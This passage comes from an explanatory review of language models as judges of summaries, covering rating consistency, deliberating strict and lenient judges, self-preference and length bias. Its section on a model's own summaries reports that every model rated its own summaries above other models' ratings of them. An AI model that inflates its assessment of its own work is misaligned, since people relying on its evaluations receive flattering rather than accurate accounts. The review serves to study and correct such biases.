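Stureborg and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for the same ratings repeatedly. Krippendorff's alpha between its answers was 0.587, lower than the 0.659 they calculated between human annotators. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier studied this inconsistency in three open models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and a smaller Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Each model rated every SummEval summary three times on each aspect, at a temperature of 0.6. Each aspect had its own prompt, which stayed the same across runs. Trials with up to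 ten runs gave similar results.

The DeepSeek and Qwen3 models repeated their coherence and consistency scores reliably. All three models had low alphas for fluency, the only aspect on which Llama was the most reliable. But a low alpha doesn't always mean that a model often changes its scores. If two runs each give 95 summaries a 5 and five summaries a 4, and only one summary gets a 4 both times, the runs agree on 92 of the 100 summaries, but alpha is just 0.16.

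Haldar and Hockenmaier found that the models agreed with themselves more than people agreed with each other. This comparison favours the models, because repeated runs of one model apply the same standard, while different experts may apply slightly different ones. If the model's standard is wrong, it will repeat its mistakes. A model that always takes off two points for short sentences could have a self-agreement of 1 and still disagree with every expert.

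The best alpha between any model and the experts was 0.726, for ratings of consistency, compared with 0.798 among the experts. Some alphas for fluency were below zero. Researchers would need to have people rate the same texts twice to find out whether models are steadier than people. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues included such a check in their annotation by repeating 5% of the samples.

Haldar and Hockenmaier tested two remedies on SummaC, a collection of six datasets in which the rater decides only whether a summary is consistent with its source. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the rater's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones, so guessing would score 50%.

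| Model | Alpha between runs | One run | Majority of three runs | Sampling turned off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

A majority vote raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Turning sampling off makes a model give the same answer every time, but it didn't make the answers more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier describe turning sampling off as harmful, though the drops in accuracy were no larger than the normal variation between runs. Adding ten labelled examples to the prompt barely changed the alphas. None of these remedies was tested on the 1-to-5 ratings.

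### Judges that deliberate

If a single model is unreliable, several might correct each other by discussing a text. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, tested this idea on 700 SummEval summaries with GPT-4o-mini and five open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters. In the main version, two copies of the same model worked as follows:

1. A "strict" judge assumed that the summary had flaws, and a "lenient" judge gave it the benefit of the doubt. Each scored all four aspects from 1 to 5.
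2. Each judge read the other's scores and reasons, then kept or changed its own scores.
3. After four rounds of revision, the researchers averaged the two judges' scores.

The table shows the results averaged over the six models. The human scores averaged 4.29.

| Method | Average score | Root mean square error | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 3.94 | 0.682 | 0.458 |
| Strict judge alone | 3.67 | 0.884 | 0.447 |
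| Lenient judge alone | 4.23 | 0.498 | 0.417 |
| Strict and lenient judges deliberating | 3.83 | 0.813 | 0.409 |
| Same, with scores hidden from each other | 3.67 | 0.994 | 0.368 |
| Two neutral judges deliberating | 3.96 | 0.687 | 0.447 |

The single judge's scores were 0.35 points too low, perhaps partly because its prompt asked it to be "strict and consistent". Having a strict and a lenient judge deliberate lowered the scores further and made the ranking worse.

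Song and colleagues report that the lenient prompt had only about a tenth of the strict prompt's effect, but they measured both effects from the human average. Compared with the single judge, the lenient prompt raised scores by 0.29 points and the strict prompt lowered them by 0.26. These effects nearly cancel out, so the two judges working alone average 3.95, close to the single judge's score. After deliberation the score was 3.83, so the strict judge had more influence on the result. This may be because a specific flaw is easier to point to than the absence of flaws.

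Scores from two neutral judges showed almost no downward shift, which suggests that the opposing roles caused the problem, not the discussion itself. Hiding the scores made the results worse, so the judges weren't simply anchoring on each other's numbers. By the end, the strict and lenient judges' scores were only 0.08 points apart on average. Someone who saw only that agreement might trust these scores more than a single judge's, although they were less accurate.

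The size of deliberation's effect on error depends heavily on GPT-4o-mini, whose error rose from 1.09 to 1.66 with deliberation. Without this model, the average error would have risen only from 0.60 to 0.64. For Qwen3.5 27B, deliberation increased the error but slightly improved the ranking, from a rho of 0.590 to 0.612.

Neutral prompts removed the extra bias, but two neutral judges were no better than one. Using two different models didn't solve the problem either. When Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 3 12B took the strict and lenient roles, the error was 0.505 or 0.528, depending on which was strict, while the larger model alone had an error of 0.414. The lenient judge had the lowest average error of all the methods, but it ranked summaries less accurately than the single judge. Its error was probably low because most SummEval summaries have high human scores, so the same leniency could increase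 the error on a set of bad summaries.

### A model's own summaries

Models may also rate their own writing too highly. In the 2026 study of newer summaries, five models rated one another's summaries and their own from 1 to 5. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues published the results with and without each model's ratings of its own summaries, so readers can estimate how much each model favoured its own work. The full average combines five ratings, so if including a model's own rating raises the average by *d* points, that rating is 5*d* points above the average of the other four.

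| Model | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.40 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

All 20 estimates are positive. One model's estimate may partly reflect its general leniency, but differences in leniency cancel out in the bottom row, because the five models can't all be more lenient than each other.

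In the study by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, self-preference was largest for faithfulness. A model that misunderstood a document when summarising it may misunderstand it in the same way when checking the summary, and so miss the error. The researchers conclude, however, that self-preference is most visible for coherence and conciseness. Including the models' own ratings reversed three comparisons with human-written summaries, all on those two aspects. GPT-5.4's summaries, for example, went from 0.02 points below the human ones on coherence to 0.13 points above. These comparisons were already close, so a small change could reverse them.

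The researchers removed direct self-preference by leaving out each model's ratings of its own summaries and averaging the other four models' ratings. This does not remove preferences that all the models share. If they all favour predictable text, for instance, they may also rate each other's summaries too highly. The method also requires models from different developers, since closely related models may favour one another's writing.

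### Length

Stureborg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models preferred longer texts. Evidence on whether length affects 1-to-5 ratings of summaries is less direct. In all five datasets in the study by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, the human-written summaries were shorter on average than the models' summaries of the same sources. The models still rated the human summaries higher for informativeness and faithfulness, so any preference for length wasn't strong enough to outweigh other differences in quality. It could still have reduced the human summaries' lead.

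A researcher with some human ratings can test for this bias by subtracting the human score from the model's score for each summary and checking whether the difference grows with length. If it does, the researcher can correct for length when calibrating the model's scores. The researcher should test the correction on summaries that weren't used to calculate it, and it may not work for much longer summaries or for a different kind of text.
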